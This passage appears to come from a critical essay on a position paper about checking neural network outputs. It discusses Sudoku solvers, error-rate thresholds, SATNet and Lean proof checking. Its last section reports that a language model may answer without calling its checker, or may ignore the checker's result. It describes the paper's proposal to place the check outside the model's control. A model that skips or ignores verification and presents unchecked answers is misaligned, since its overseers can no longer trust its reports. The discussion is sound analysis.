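Sudoku is also an odd example for their design. They estimate that a check takes less than a microsecond and a network's answer about 10 milliseconds. An exact solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, so it is more than 200 times faster than the network it is supposed to back up. We could leave out the network for typed Sudokus. The design makes more sense for problems where exact solving is slow, or where a network has to read the input.

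*Position* also states what would refute it: a purely neural system with violations on fewer than 1 per cent of cases, on a benchmark registered in advance whose inputs differ from those in training. The system may not use a solver or checker when answering, and its architecture may not enforce the rules. Recent results come close:

| System | Wrong boards | Harder than in training? |
|---|---|---|
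| AKOrN, lowest energy | 10.5% | yes |
| AKOrN, highest confidence | 5.6% | yes |
| Cellular automaton | 1.5% | yes |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 0.2% | no, same benchmark |

*C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) got the second result by running AKOrN 4,096 times per board, as before, but choosing the answer with the highest average confidence instead of the lowest energy. This nearly halved the error rate, so the 10.5 per cent was not a limit of the network. The cellular automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues is half a percentage point from the threshold. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) passed the threshold without an external checker, but on the benchmark used for training.

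Passing the test would refute less than *Position* suggests. Its main argument is that an average can't show whether a particular answer is correct, and that would still be true at an error rate of 0.9 per cent. However, the claim that extra computation "provides no mechanism to distinguish correct from incorrect outputs" is too strong. AKOrN solves 51.7 per cent of the harder boards with one attempt and 94.4 per cent when it picks the most confident of many attempts, so its confidence helps to identify correct answers, though it doesn't prove that any of them is correct.

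### Objections and replies

There are finitely many 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, so some fixed circuit solves them all. Kong, Zhang and Liu are therefore wrong, for 9×9 Sudoku, to say that architecture alone can't close the gap between relaxed and exact answers "without resolving P vs. NP". They also cite a theorem that any network approximating a computable function is wrong on some inputs, which can't hold for a finite set of puzzles because a large enough network could store every answer. The conclusion holds without either claim. The existence of a perfect network doesn't mean the one we trained is perfect, and if we check its answers, we don't need to know whether it is.

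A more serious objection is that checking requires rules that someone has already written down. Violations can have serious consequences, as the third condition requires, even when no one has done so. *Position* replies that a partial check is still better than none. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity. That is reasonable, but only test results then support the toxicity estimate. When a layer like SATNet is used to discover unknown rules, test results are likewise the only support for anything it learns that the known rules don't cover. Decoding would let an expert inspect the learned rules, but proving them equivalent to the true rules would again require having the true rules.

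A checker can also approve a correct solution to the wrong puzzle. If a network misreads a printed digit and the altered board still has a solution, the finished grid will obey every rule. Often the altered board has no solution, which exposes the mistake. But if the network consistently swaps two digits, the finished grid is still valid, and only labels or another look at the picture can reveal the error. *Position* acknowledges that in NeurASP the errors move from reasoning to reading, but argues that this has an advantage, because the two kinds of error can then be found and fixed separately.

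### Language models that reason in text

A language model that writes out its reasoning doesn't answer by solving a semidefinite program (SDP), so the failures of these relaxations don't carry over. The basic SDP gives a perfect score to two contradictory parity equations. A language model can add the equations to find the contradiction, or write a program that does Gaussian elimination on thousands of them. It may make mistakes, but we can't predict which ones from the orthogonal vectors that achieve the SDP's perfect score.

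Testing has the same limits for a language model as for SATNet. Three hundred correct answers give the same 1 per cent bound on the error rate, and that bound no longer applies when the questions change. *Position* reports that GPT-5 solved only 33 per cent of a challenge set of Sudoku variants, but GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the figure can't be used to judge current ones.

For language models, the counterpart of a Sudoku checker is a proof checker such as Lean. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so readers of a checked proof don't have to know how often the model that wrote it makes mistakes. *Position* cites a 2025 system that used Lean to check each step of its search and proved 95.08 per cent of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems. Another model proved about 53 per cent with single attempts, but the two models differed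 and used different amounts of search, so we can't credit the whole difference to the checker. Proof checkers also work on much harder problems, including the October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

A language model with access to a checker may still fail to use it properly. *Position* lists three ways this happens: the model answers without calling the checker, translates the problem incorrectly, or ignores the result. The paper therefore proposes putting the check outside the model's control, so that every answer has to pass it. This prevents skipped checks and ignored results, but not wrong translations. If the formal statement differs from the question someone meant to ask, Lean will still accept a correct proof of that statement, just as a Sudoku checker accepts a valid grid for a misread puzzle. A person still has to compare the statement with the question, though this usually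 takes much less work than checking the proof.
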